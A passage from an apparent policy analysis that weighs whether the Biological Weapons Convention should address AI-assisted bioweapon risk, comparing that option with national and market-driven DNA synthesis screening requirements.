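| Revision as fast as the problem | Not met: review conferences meet about every five years | Partly met: companies can update software quickly if the treaty sets only the general duty |
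| Agreed evidence of harm | Partly met: governments accept the danger of biological weapons, but experts disagree about how much AI adds | Met: the danger of known pathogens does not depend on AI |
| Countable control point in few hands | Partly met: a few companies run the leading closed models, but open-weight copies spread | Partly met: most capacity belongs to companies that screen, but benchtop machines are spreading |
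| Definable scope | Partly met: the ban on weapons is clear, but medical and harmful questions overlap | Partly met: lists cover known pathogens better than new designs |
| Shared cause or negative spillover | Met: the convention bans the weapons that AI might help to make, and its promise to share biology may spread the skills | Met: the same link applies |
| Tools that act on the causes | Not met: the convention has no AI testers or inspectors | Partly met: parties must prevent such weapons through national measures, but nobody checks |
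| Mandate, membership and decision rule | Partly met: the ban covers the subject and nearly every state is a party, but any party can block a decision | Partly met: the same strengths and weakness apply |

DNA screening scores better mainly because it avoids the parts of the problem that are specific to AI. Governments do not have to agree on how capable a model is or inspect the company that made it. For the same reason, it protects against only part of the risk, since an attacker might obtain a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

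### Whether a weak host should take on more

Critics could reasonably say that a treaty that provides no way to inspect laboratories should not be extended to cover AI. Its few staff already struggle to support the existing work, and a new dispute could prevent the agreement that delegates hope to reach in December. The talks on autonomous weapons disrupted the forum that hosted them in a similar way. A vague promise on AI might also let governments claim that they had dealt with the danger.

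Supporters can answer that the hardest political question is already settled, because the parties have renounced biological weapons. They would not have to give up a lawful military option, whereas they would with autonomous weapons. An epidemic could also harm every state, including the one that started it. In terms of the earlier example of two rival states, each side gains little by continuing and both could lose a lot, so an agreement should be easier to reach.

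The Soviet programme is strong evidence against taking this shared interest for granted, because Soviet leaders evidently thought secret biological weapons were worth having even after renouncing them. Lewis adds that China might enter talks to slow American progress, and that agreement becomes harder with every additional participant. States that share an opposition to biological weapons can therefore agree on a ban more easily than on how to verify it.

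The critics' objection holds for any task that the BWC itself would have to perform, such as testing models or investigating an AI company, but it is weaker for tasks that governments perform at home. Article IV already obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. The 2027 review conference could record a shared understanding that this duty includes screening synthetic DNA, and could recommend the ISO standard. Such an understanding would need consensus but no amendment or ratification.

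Washington might also accept this approach. White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejects global control of AI and has urged countries to legislate for themselves, according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). A duty to pass national screening laws fits that position better than an international inspectorate would.

National laws leave gaps, however. Even if suppliers with 95 per cent of the world's capacity screen their orders, a malicious buyer will look for one that does not. Large markets could narrow that gap without waiting for consensus in Geneva. The EU could require screening from every company that sells synthetic DNA there, and the United States could deny research funding to laboratories that buy from suppliers that do not screen. Suppliers elsewhere would then have a commercial reason to screen, much as the Kigali Amendment's trade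 ban gives states outside it a reason to join.

Raising AI in December would be poor timing, since delegates have five days to finish a text they have worked on for four years. They could instead complete the scientific mechanism and make AI one of its first subjects after the review conference. In August a few individual delegates were already wondering whether another forum might do more to control biological weapons. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons, an obvious choice. The protocol could be a basis for investigating attacks and organising scientific advice, but it does not require states to stop people from making the weapons, so it would be a poor basis for DNA screening.
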